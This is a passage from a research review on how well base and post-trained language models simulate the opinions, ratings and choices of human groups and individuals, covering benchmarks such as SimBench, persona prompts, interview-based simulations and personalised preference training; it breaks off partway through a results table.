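The best test of this is *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), which compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on more than 10,000 human decisions in games such as bargaining and negotiation. In games with several rounds, where people reward cooperation and retaliate against bad treatment, base models predicted choices better nearly ten times as often as post-trained models did. Post-trained models predicted better in one-shot textbook games and choices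 between lotteries, where people more often follow normative theory. They also predicted better in the first round of the longer games, before there was anything to retaliate for.

A general loss of ability would not produce this reversal. Narrowing might contribute to it, since confident predictions score well when people behave predictably. But one would expect this pattern from a model that predicts what people *should* do.

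The third explanation applies less directly to surveys, because questions about household finances or the economy have no correct answer in this sense, though raters may find some answers more acceptable than others. The post-trained models tend not to express dislike, even when answering as a character who feels it. This looks like the same effect, but favoring politeness instead of logic.

None of this shows that human feedback is the cause, because most of these models had also been through other kinds of post-training. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tested the Tülu models on an international survey at successive stages of their training. Instruction tuning removed about half the spread of answers, and preference training restored a little of it. Further training can also make a model better at predicting people's behavior, as Binz and colleagues found with Centaur, which was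 trained on human responses from earlier experiments.

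## Estimating how a group's answers divide

When a model estimates how a group's answers divide instead of answering as each member, it answers only once, so its tendency to repeat itself does much less harm. Grief-Albert and colleagues told post-trained models to give whole percentages that add up to 100, and to estimate them for the group in the prompt, not the general public. If a model estimates a 70/30 split for a town whose residents divide 60/40, its total variation distance (TVD) is 0.1.

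### Describing a coin and flipping it

Meister and colleagues first tested a case where the prompt gave the model all the information it needed. They told it how often a biased coin comes up heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probability the model assigned to the token "H" should have matched the stated frequency, but it was often far off. The results were much closer when they asked the model to write out the probabilities or produce a sequence of 30 flips.

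They then used the same three methods on questions about opinions and tastes. They took 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA for six American groups, and 100 questions from international surveys, chosen because countries differed most on them. For a third set, 346 people rated how likely they were to read books from a list of 235.

The prompts described the group in one of two ways. Persona steering only asked the model to answer as, for example, a group of Democrats. Few-shot steering added the group's real answer distributions for the five most similar questions. The table gives the average TVD over both kinds of prompt and all three sets of questions. Guessing that the group divided evenly among the answers scored 0.363.

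| Model | Stated percentages | String of 30 answers | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | Not reported |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | Not reported |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Every model did best when it stated percentages. The probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters were less accurate than an even split across the answers. Judged by those probabilities alone, GPT-4 would have seemed to have almost no information about these groups.

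Some of that knowledge was still in the letter probabilities. Flattening them, by raising each to a power below one and rescaling, cut GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273. We would expect this if post-training had mainly sharpened the probabilities by raising the odds to a high power, as the formula for reward training predicts, because flattening reverses that. But the same correction only reduced Llama's error to 0.469, so sharpening cannot be the only source of Llama's error.

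Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Opus's error was 44% higher when it wrote out 30 answers than when it stated percentages, and GPT-3.5's was 9% higher. Part of the gap is due to chance, since even 30 random draws from the true distribution would have an average error of 0.115.

Crowd workers did the same task on the American and book questions. Their error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 was the only model that did worse than they did. Meister and colleagues do not find this very encouraging. People are known to misjudge what the other political party thinks, and nobody would replace a survey with participants' guesses about each other.

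Real examples helped the people and every model except GPT-3.5. When given only a persona, the models estimated that 25% of Democrats would be "very likely" to read a book, but the real figure was 12%. Few-shot prompts greatly reduced this error.

For researchers who need individual simulated answers, Meister and colleagues suggest asking the model for percentages and using a separate program to sample from them. This works for one question. But if the program draws the answers to a second question independently, the simulated residents who want the street closed will be no more likely than the others to want a new cycle path. The totals for both questions could be right, but the relationship between the answers would be lost.

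### How SimBench scores a model

Three sets of questions are a narrow basis for judging a general ability. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets into one benchmark and tests 45 models on it. Besides opinion surveys, the datasets cover moral dilemmas, choices between lotteries, personality questionnaires, ratings of jokes and factual questions that people often get wrong. The participants come from more than 130 countries. The benchmark's two parts contain 7,167 test cases about whole populations, such as American crowd workers, and 6,343 about groups defined by a single attribute, such as an age bracket.

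The score measures how much closer a model comes to the human distribution than an even guess does:

S = 100 × (1 − model's TVD / even guess's TVD)

A perfect match scores 100 and an even guess scores 0. On a question where people split evenly, the even guess has no error, so the formula would divide by zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the even guess's average error over the whole dataset.

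Suppose a dataset has two questions, and people divide 60/40 on the first and 90/10 on the second. An even guess of 50/50 has errors of 0.1 and 0.4, which average 0.25. A model that predicts 70/30 and 80/20 is off by 0.1 both times, so it scores 100 × (1 − 0.1/0.25) = 60 on each question. The even guess scores 60 on the first question and −60 on the second. Its average is 0 by design, but it scores well on questions where people are closely divided.

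Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.80. Its average TVD was 0.191, compared with 0.348 for an even guess. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 followed at about 34.5, and the best base model, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2, scored 15.90. Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. All 45 date from spring 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

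Models did best on survey questions about opinions and attitudes, and worse on what people choose in lotteries and moral dilemmas. On questionnaires about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, even the leading models often did worse than a guess that split the answers equally among the options. Hu and colleagues suspect that training a model to be a good assistant makes manipulative or conspiracy-minded people harder for it to simulate. That would fit the reluctance to express dislike that Lyman and colleagues found.

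### Size, reasoning and difficult groups

Scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. The tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored −0.15, 16.56 and 28.40, a gain of about five points for each doubling in size. The pattern was less regular in the base models, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 1.21, lower than the 8-billion-parameter one at 4.12.

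More reasoning hardly changed the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell to 39.46 when it could reason for up to 4,000 tokens, and o4-mini rose from 27.77 to 28.99 with longer reasoning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4.1's score by 1.4 points and raised DeepSeek-V3's by 0.3. Hu and colleagues suggest that deliberation leads models to overestimate how rational people are.

A later test supports the finding on reasoning but not the one on size. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), GPT-5 scored 59.1 with a medium amount of reasoning and 60.0 with a minimal amount. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 61.0, while the larger GPT-4.1 scored 50.4. Size may help mostly because larger models know more, though the evidence for this comes from only eight models. Among them, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a test that demands broad knowledge,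 and at 0.48 with a test of competition mathematics.

Describing a particular group made the task harder. Hu and colleagues took the five leading models and compared their scores for a group with their scores for the general population on the same question. The score fell for every model, by between 1.3 and 4.6 points. The fall depended more on the kind of group:

| Attribute that defines the group | Average change in score |
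|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.9 |
| Political party or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

The researchers had chosen questions on which groups differ most, so the fall would probably be smaller on typical questions. The order may also partly reflect how much each attribute matters to people's answers. If men and women answer a question almost alike, a model can use the whole population's figure for both and lose little accuracy. It would lose more by doing this for people who attend religious services every week and people who never do, because their answers differ more.

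### Agreement and disagreement

SimBench's best-known result is about how post-training changes a model's estimates. For 13 pairs of models, Hu and colleagues subtracted the base model's score from the instruction-tuned version's score. They use "instruction-tuned" to include models that later had preference training. They then grouped the questions by how much people disagreed, using normalized entropy, which is 0 when everybody gives the same answer and 1 when answers divide evenly among the options.

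The tuned versions gained up to 40 points where people nearly all agreed. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.94 across the groups of questions, and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8. Above that, the base models were better. For a question with two options, entropy is 0.81 when answers split 75/25 and 0.97 when they split 60/40. On this evidence, the tuned model should do better on a question that 95% of residents answer the same way, while the base model should do better on whether to close the main street.

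Hu and colleagues call this an alignment-simulation trade-off and attribute it to the training objectives. Pretraining heavily penalizes a model for giving a low probability to something people write, so the model learns to cover the whole range of what people write. Feedback training then narrows that range.

The base models' lead on divided questions may reflect less knowledge than it seems to, because giving every answer about the same probability also does well on those questions. This could explain some of their lead, but not their whole performance, since most of them beat the even guess overall.

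### Separating the two effects

Tuned models hold all the top places, which may seem odd if tuning hurts on divided questions. Hu and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which splits a cause's effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. Here the cause is instruction tuning, the outcome is the SimBench score, and the intermediate variable is the entropy of the model's predicted distribution.

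They fitted two regressions, both of which controlled for the dataset, the model family and how much people disagreed.

1. The first estimated how tuning changes the entropy of the predictions, which came out 0.11 lower in tuned models.
2. The second estimated how the score depends on tuning and entropy together. At a given entropy, tuned models scored 6.46 points higher. Raising entropy from 0 to 1 would add 15.60 points.

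The effect through entropy is the product of −0.11 and 15.60, which is −1.74 with unrounded figures. The total effect of tuning is then

6.46 − 1.74 = 4.72 points.

So tuned models lose a little by spreading their predictions too narrowly, but gain much more from something else. Hu and colleagues think the gain probably comes from following instructions better, including the instruction to answer for a particular group, but their analysis does not measure this. The 6.46 points are the difference that remains after accounting for entropy, so they include the effect of any other difference in how the two kinds of model completed the test.

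Hu and colleagues had the tuned models state percentages, but they read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters. Every comparison between the two kinds of model therefore changes both the training and the method, and no regression on these data can separate their effects. For tuned models, they also measured the lost entropy from the stated percentages, not from the replies a model would give as a member of the group.

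### Why base models win in some studies and lose in others

Hu and colleagues used two methods so that they could test each kind of model at its best. When they tried letter probabilities on several tuned models, every one did much worse than with stated percentages, and many scored far below zero. Using the best method for each kind of model is sensible for someone choosing a simulator, but it is less suitable for finding out what training did to a model's knowledge.

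Much of the apparent conflict with the emulation studies disappears once the methods stand side by side:

| Study | How the base model answered | How the tuned model answered | Closer to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grief-Albert and colleagues | Replies as group members | Replies as group members | Base |
| Grief-Albert and colleagues, check on Qwen3 | Letter probabilities | Letter probabilities | Base |
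| Grief-Albert and colleagues | Stated percentages | Stated percentages | Tuned in two pairs, nearly level in the third |
| Hu and colleagues | Letter probabilities | Stated percentages | Tuned, at larger sizes |

Santurkar and colleagues also read letter probabilities from both kinds of model, and the base models again usually came closer. Tuned models do worse than base models when the distribution is taken from their own choices, but tend to do better when they can describe the distribution. SimBench tests each kind of model with its stronger method, and the larger tuned models do better than the base models.

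Hu and colleagues' prompts may also have favoured the tuned models. They told base models that they were a group of people with certain characteristics, then asked a multiple-choice question. Grief-Albert and colleagues used unfinished interviews, which look more like pretraining text.

Size matters as well, because stating percentages is itself a skill. SimBench's results for Olmo 2 show this at each stage of training:

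| Olmo 2 model | Base | After instruction tuning | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.56 | −11.36 | −19.62 | −21.36 |
| 13 billion parameters | 13.83 | −20.54 | 9.42 | 9.59 |
| 32 billion parameters | 15.90 | 11.28 | 19.80 | 18.32 |

The last three columns all use stated percentages, so they can be compared directly. Preference training with DPO lowered the score by 8 points in the smallest model but raised it by 30 in the middle one (13 billion parameters) and by 8.5 in the largest, so it does not always make a model's estimates worse. The middle model's score of −20.54 after instruction tuning is so much worse than an even guess that the model may have performed poorly on the task itself. If so, DPO may have fixed that problem without adding any knowledge of people.

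SimBench also uses the same method to compare Centaur, the Llama model that Binz and colleagues trained on people's choices in experiments, with its base model. Centaur scored 8.54 and the base model scored 1.21. Like a base model, Centaur did better as people disagreed more. The ordinary assistant version of the same Llama scored 16.56 with stated percentages and did best where people agreed.

### Estimates from 2026 models

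The newest results come from tests other than SimBench. In one of them, Grief-Albert and colleagues' economic survey, Claude Opus 4.6 had about half the error of a guess that answers divide evenly among the options.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on European surveys. The prompts gave the national result for each question, and the models only had to predict how a group within the country departed from it, which makes their errors look much smaller than those in SimBench. On 400 random cases from opinion surveys, the TVD was about 0.061, compared with 0.068 for a simple statistical model that added each group's usual departure to the national figure. The language models' advantage was therefore real but modest.

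On 1,000 cases with questions that were not in Imam's training data, Opus 5 had an error of 0.037 and Opus 5.5 had an error of 0.033. Repeating the national figure gave an error of 0.056 on the full set of such questions. Imam's own specialised model did worse than both Claude models, with an error of 0.047. He founded the company that develops it, so he had no commercial reason to favour Claude.

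He also checked whether the models predicted the direction in which groups differ from the national figure. In the opinion surveys, 382 of these differences were larger than sampling noise. For 14–20% of them, the Claude models predicted exactly the national figure. When they predicted a difference, they got its direction right 87–88% of the time.

Newer models have not shown the same knowledge when they answer as members of groups. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Terra on four questions from the World Values Survey. The models answered as members of several hundred groups, each defined by a combination of attributes such as country, age and education, and their answers were either sampled or read from the probabilities of the answer letters. The median accuracy was about 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. But the simulated answers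 gave almost no indication of which groups resembled each other, since the median rank correlation between the simulated and real distances between pairs of groups was only about 0.06.

A model that predicted the national answer for every group would also have fairly high accuracy and no such correlation. A model can therefore have a low average error and still fail to predict how shopkeepers differ from the young.

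### Whether a stated distribution is stable

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families the same question up to 20 times to see how much each model's answer changed. Each model received a description of a traveller, a departure airport and a list of 300 American airports, and had to give a probability for each destination. The researchers repeated the test with 300 restaurants and 300 household products.

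The most likely destinations settled after a few answers. About half of the pairs of answers compared had the same top five destinations, though not always in the same order. The less likely destinations kept changing, and together they accounted for nearly 40% of the probability. Averaging a handful of answers is therefore enough to identify the most likely destinations, but not to measure the probabilities of the rare ones. A survey question with four options instead of 300 airports would leave much less room for such variation.

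Different models gave very different distributions. Llama's 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models gave the same most likely destination for only 6 of the 20 traveller descriptions. The average overlap between their top-five lists was 0.12, where 1 would mean identical lists. Changing the traveller's age in the prompt shifted one model's distribution about as much as switching between these two models, and switching to the 8-billion-parameter model shifted it more.

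Huang and colleagues did not compare any of these distributions with real travellers' choices, so the results do not show which model was closest, or whether any was close. A model that gives 30/70 for the town every time is stable but wrong. Disagreement between models is more informative than stability, because at most one of two conflicting distributions can be correct. Huang and colleagues recommend always reporting which model produced an estimate. Until someone has checked the estimate against people's answers, the choice of model may determine the result as much as the question does.

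## What descriptions of a group or person add

Most of the simulated people so far were based on a demographic profile, a line or two in the prompt stating an age, gender, party or country. Researchers who use profiles assume that naming a group moves a model's answers towards that group's answers. A test of profiles should check whether they change the model's answers, whether they move those answers towards the group's, and whether they improve predictions of individuals.

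Suppose a model with no profile predicts that 60% of the town's residents want to close the main street. A researcher then gives it the profile of a shopkeeper. The true figure for shopkeepers is 35%. If the prediction rises to 70%, the profile has moved it in the wrong direction. If it drops to 10%, the direction is right, but the prediction is now 25 points too low instead of 25 points too high.

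A profile improves a guess about one person only when it changes which answer is most likely. Without a profile, the best guess for any resident is "yes". For a shopkeeper it is "no", so knowing people's trades raises the chance of guessing a shopkeeper's answer correctly from 35% to 65%. Learning that someone is under thirty doesn't help, because 75% of that group say yes and "yes" was already the best guess.

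### Rating texts as a member of a group

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested the first two points on 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, including 11 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The models rated how intimate a tweet was, how offensive a Reddit comment was, or how polite a workplace email was, each on a five-point scale. The researchers had 43,402 human ratings of 7,210 texts, from 971 people who had stated their gender, age, race and education.

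They read off the probability a model gave to each of the five answer letters and compared this distribution with one group's ratings of the same text:

similarity = 1 − (Wasserstein distance / 4)

An answer on a five-point scale can be misplaced by at most four steps, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The effect of a profile is the model's similarity to the group named in the profile when it is given the profile, minus its similarity to that group without it. A positive number means the profile moved the model towards the group.

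For example, four men and four women rated a Reddit comment about politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Two of the women chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle of the scale and one chose "very offensive". When given a profile of a woman, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model assigned a probability of 84% to "not offensive at all" and almost none to "very offensive". Its similarity to the women's ratings rose from 0.64 to 0.67, even though its probabilities didn't reflect how much the women disagreed.

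With no profile, the models came closest to white and college-educated raters and matched men and women about equally well. The similarity score was higher for white raters than for Black raters by 0.089 in base models and 0.047 in tuned models. The larger gap in base models may reflect the small number of ratings rather than greater bias. Each text had only about six ratings, often with just one from a Black or Asian rater. A single rating puts the group's whole distribution on one point, which base models can't match closely because they spread their probability widely.

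When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one random rating per group for each text, the base models' gaps shrank sharply and a few reversed. The tuned models' gaps also shrank, but every tuned model still matched white raters best. The tuned models' gap is therefore better established than the base models', although it is smaller. The closer match to college-educated raters is less consistent, since nine of the 12 tuned models came closest to people with a high-school education or less when rating offensiveness.

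Adding a profile helped 10 of the 11 base models, by 0.014 on average. Among the 12 tuned models, it helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two. The average effect on the tuned models was close to zero, but profiles moved them towards white raters, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree, and away from Black and Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees. The shift away was largest for Black raters, at 0.033 across the three tasks and 0.074 on offensiveness. For Black women, it was 0.087 on offensiveness.

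Occhipinti and colleagues describe this as a move towards majority groups and away from minorities. This description fits the results for race better than the results for education, where the most educated group lost and the least educated gained.

To show what went wrong, the table compares two distances on a scale from 0 to 1: how far a group's average rating actually was from the average of all raters, and how far the profile moved the tuned models' output.

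| Task and group | Real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black raters | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, white raters | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness, Black raters | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Politeness, Asian raters | −0.027 | +0.029 |

With the profile, the model exaggerated a real difference for Black raters on offensiveness, predicted one for women that did not exist, and got the direction of the difference wrong for Asian raters on politeness.

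Even where profiles helped, they may not have added knowledge of the group. The models initially underrated politeness, at 0.38 against a human average of 0.58, so almost any increase brought their ratings closer to everyone's. Only five of the 11 profiles examined moved the politeness ratings in the direction the group actually differed. The base models' gains on offensiveness probably have a similar cause, because these models initially overrated it and most profiles lowered their ratings.

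Larger tuned models matched human ratings better overall, but profiles didn't help them more than they helped smaller ones. Rewriting the profile as an interview in which the simulated rater introduces themselves made the profile's effect on tuned models negative for all 16 groups. Occhipinti and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may cause the uneven effects. But the tuned versions of models such as Olmo 3 had also received preference training, so the comparison can't show which stage is responsible.

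Surveys give similar results. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models on ten American and Canadian surveys. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The Claude models in Imam's European study were more accurate than the national figure, but his prompts had supplied that figure, so the models only had to adjust it.

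Ratto found that models exaggerated the differences between groups on some topics and flattened them on others. In a Pew Research Center report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate these differences and make some opinions look nearly universal. Smith's companion report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), found that "digital twins", which are simulations of specific people, were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

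### Whether the effect of a description carries over

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested when the effect of a profile, measured on one model, also holds for new questions, another model or a different prompt. They changed one attribute at a time, such as a person's attitude to risk, and measured how much this changed the model's odds of choosing answer A over answer B. They covered 57 attributes and seven pairs of open base and post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

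Post-training usually made the models react more strongly to descriptions. Across pairs of base and post-trained models, the average effect after post-training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times as large as before. In Olmo 3, instruction tuning strengthened most effects but weakened those of gender. Preference training with DPO changed the effects more evenly. In the three model families where Zhou and colleagues could separate the stages, multiplying every effect by the same number removed 69–78% of the error in predicting the effects after DPO, but only 3–37% for instruction tuning.

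They then fitted a separate multiplier for each attribute and type of question on 181 questions and used these to predict the effects on 45 new ones. In Olmo 3, where this worked best, the typical error was about 4% lower than with one common multiplier, so the differences between the multipliers carried over to new questions, but only modestly.

The pattern did not carry over well to other models. Multipliers taken from a different model, with only their overall strength adjusted, predicted worse than a single common multiplier in 40 of 42 cases. Rewording the prompt also made earlier measurements less useful, but changing the examples in it or the country it mentioned often did little harm.

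Adding more detail also weakened each trait's effect on base models. Within a full profile, a single trait had only 2–10% of the effect it had alone. The other details may have changed the trait's meaning, or the trait may have been harder to notice in a longer prompt. Zhou and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

A strong reaction to a profile also doesn't show that a model is accurate. On OpinionQA's American surveys, the version of a model that reacted more to profiles matched people worse in six of eight comparisons. That version was always the post-trained one, so other effects of post-training could explain the result. Flattening its overconfident probabilities nearly removed the disadvantage, but flattening can't correct a model that puts two groups in the wrong order.

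On a separate set of survey questions, the models got the direction of the difference between groups right 57–70% of the time. Two halves of the human respondents agreed on the direction 95% of the time. These models are small, and Imam's Claude models were right 87–88% of the time when they predicted a difference.

### A profile or a record of past ratings

If prompting does not bring out much knowledge about groups, training might supply it. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, to predict individual people's ratings. The data covered five tasks and came from 2,614 raters. Occhipinti and colleagues later reused three of the tasks, and the other two were rating the safety of chatbot conversations and the sentiment of tweets.

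One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both. Although the ID number is arbitrary, it lets the model connect all of a rater's ratings in the training data and learn, for example, that rater 72 rarely finds anything offensive.

The researchers first tested the models on new texts rated by people whose other ratings were in the training data. Demographics improved the predictions a little on all five tasks, and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers did not improve the predictions further. The models with ID numbers also predicted the distribution of ratings more accurately on texts that people disagreed about.

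The second test used raters who were not in the training data. For these raters, adding demographics to the text gave almost no improvement. If the model had learned how, say, older women tend to rate comments, demographics should have helped it predict the ratings of an older woman who was not in the training data.

In the first test, Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics helped most with raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, and did not consistently help with raters who shared a common combination. If the data include only one Asian man in his sixties with a graduate degree, that description identifies him. The explanation is that the model had mostly learned to recognise individuals by their profiles. This fits the Psych-201 result, where adding a participant's details to a long record of their choices made almost no difference.

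Demographics may be more useful to a model designed around them. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) built a model that chooses a few of several small networks for each rating task, based on the text, the rater and the rater's demographics. It beat every alternative, including a fine-tuned Llama, for every demographic group in a dataset of toxic comments with more than 17,000 raters. It did best where raters disagreed a lot and demographics predicted their ratings. On conversation safety, where demographics mattered little, the fine-tuned Llama did best.

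The model also receives the rater's identity, so these results are weaker evidence for the value of demographics than they may seem. In four of the five datasets, 85–92% of raters appeared in both the training and test data, and in the toxicity data 40% did. The results show that a better design can use identity and demographics together, but not that demographics alone would be enough to predict the ratings of someone who wasn't in the training data.

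### Two hours of interview

An interview gives a model far more information than four attributes do. Park and colleagues had an AI voice interviewer interview each of their 1,052 participants for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Participants also completed surveys, a personality test, five economic games with real money and five experiments.

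The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 answer as each participant, using different information about that person. They withheld the answer they wanted to predict and removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The table shows how often the predictions matched the participants' answers on 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
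|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Short self-description by the participant | 59.7% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Participant's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The demographic profile was hardly more accurate than giving everybody the most common answer. The interview raised accuracy by nine percentage points over the profile. The interview and survey together closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and the consistency of people's own answers. A conventional statistical model using demographics and other survey answers did almost as well, at 72.6%, but its training required other participants' answers to the same questions.

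Much shorter interviews might be enough. Removing a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Bullet-point summaries reached 68.7%, so how people phrased their answers adds little. For about one question in ten, the answer was in the interview despite the filtering, and for about four in ten, the interview gave some basis for inferring it. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

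Park and colleagues also had the model answer the same questions with no information about anyone, to check whether the simulations resembled the particular person or a generic one. The demographic simulations agreed with these generic answers 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. The simulations based on interview and survey answers agreed with the generic answers 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time.

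The extra information did not help with the economic games, in which participants decided, for example, how much money to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with a demographic profile and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28. The simulated people made choices closer to those that earn the most money than the real people did, regardless of how much the model had read about each person.

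### Competing with the average answer

The first version of the interview study, from 2024, reported that the simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. The same calculation on the current figures gives 87% for the interview simulations and 75% for always giving the most common answer, which uses no information about the individual.

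Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) examined this problem in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, using four public datasets of simulated people but not the interview study. They split each answer into the average human answer to the question and the person's deviation from it. If residents rate the street closure 3.4 out of 5 on average and a shopkeeper gives it 1, her deviation is −2.4. A model can come close to many people's answers by predicting the average of 3.4, but only the deviation is specific to the shopkeeper.

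They compared the language models with a baseline that predicts each person's answer as the average of other participants' answers. They also subtracted each question's average human answer from the real and predicted answers, then squared the correlation between the two sets of differences. This measures how much of the variation in people's differences from the average the predictions explain.

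| Dataset and model | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the average answer | Variation in deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| 2016 American election survey, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The average answer did best every time, even though it uses no information about the person. Accuracy scores based on distance from the real answer favor it, because an average is rarely very far off. The measure in the last column doesn't favor it, and those figures are low too.

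To test whether even this small share was real, Ahn and colleagues gave each Megastudy participant's set of predictions to another participant in the same study and recalculated the score, 10,000 times. This leaves every total unchanged but matches the predictions with the wrong people. The variation explained fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%, so the original predictions did contain a little information about specific people.

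Some of what the models missed was unpredictable noise. Twin-2K-500 participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in deviations was stable over that time. Ahn and colleagues think no predictor could explain more than this stable share. The model explained 5.3% of the variation, about a twelfth of that limit. Nearly all the stable variation was specific to the question, and only 6 of the 61 percentage points came from some people's tendency to give higher answers to everything. The model recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

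Richer descriptions improved predictions slightly. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the variation in participants' answers with no description, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with a full record of earlier surveys and tests. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better. A simple regression on the same records explained 9%, so the records contained information that the language model didn't use. However, the regression could also learn from other participants' answers to the question.

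In the interview study, by contrast, the simulations clearly beat the most common answer. One likely reason for the difference is how closely the description relates to the question. In Twin-2K-500, the model recovered about a quarter of the stable question-specific variation on ten questions about support for policies, but under 1% on 29 other questions. The General Social Survey's questions are largely about attitudes and circumstances, which a life story and earlier survey answers often cover, while containing much less about how someone will play an economic game.

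## Predicting the raters themselves

Predicting a rater means predicting which AI answers a person will prefer, not how they will respond to a survey. Researchers can rarely test this on the people whose feedback trained a model, because those people are no longer available. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries in September 2025, almost two years after they had rated answers for the original dataset. They tested whether training a model on someone's old ratings produces answers that person prefers, and whether another model can predict the person's choices.

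### Training on one person's ratings

The experiment compared four models. The first, the generic model, was an unchanged Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The second was the same Llama after DPO on the pooled PRISM ratings, with no information about who had given them. The third learned from the same ratings but also received each rater's ID. The fourth had no extra training but received a profile of the participant in its prompt. Every profile included demographics, and for some participants it also included their stated preferences and a summary of their past choices written by GPT-4o.

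The third model used personalised DPO, a method from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024). The model converts a person's ID into ten vectors and processes them before the prompt, as if they were ten extra words. Training adjusts these vectors together with the rest of the model. In PRISM-X, each person's vectors are a mixture of ten components that all participants share, so participants differ only in the ten weights of their mixtures.

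Ordinary DPO calculates a margin m for each comparison, which measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one:

m = β × ( log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

The loss is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). In personalised DPO, the probabilities π also depend on the ID u, and the loss has two parts:

loss = −α × log σ(m(u)) − (1 − α) × log σ(m(u₀))

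Here u is the rater's own ID, and u₀ is a generic ID that the model uses for anyone whose ratings were not in its training data. Both parts use the same comparisons, and Kirk and colleagues weighted the two parts equally (α = 0.5).

Suppose sixty residents of the town prefer "yes" on closing the main street and forty prefer "no". Ordinary DPO starts with an average loss of 0.69 and cannot get below 0.67, because each step towards "yes" increases the loss on forty comparisons. The generic part of the personalised loss has the same limit. But the personal part can fall almost to zero if the shopkeepers' weights lead the model to "no" and the students' weights lead it to "yes". The IDs provide no extra information where everybody agrees.

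### What the participants preferred

Each participant completed four rounds. Three covered the kinds of conversation in the original PRISM study, and the fourth, on emotional wellbeing, was new. In each round the participant wrote an opening message, saw a reply from each of the four unlabelled models, and picked a favourite. They then talked with all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. The developers had told all the models to keep their answers to about 50 words.

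The table shows how often each model gave the favourite opening reply and how it compared with the generic model. The columns marked "equal length" adjust statistically for how much text the models wrote.

| Model | Favourite opening reply | Chosen how many times as often as generic | Same, equal length | Rating compared with generic | Same, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised tuning | 31.8% | 1.46 | 1.14 | +5.8 | +3.3 |
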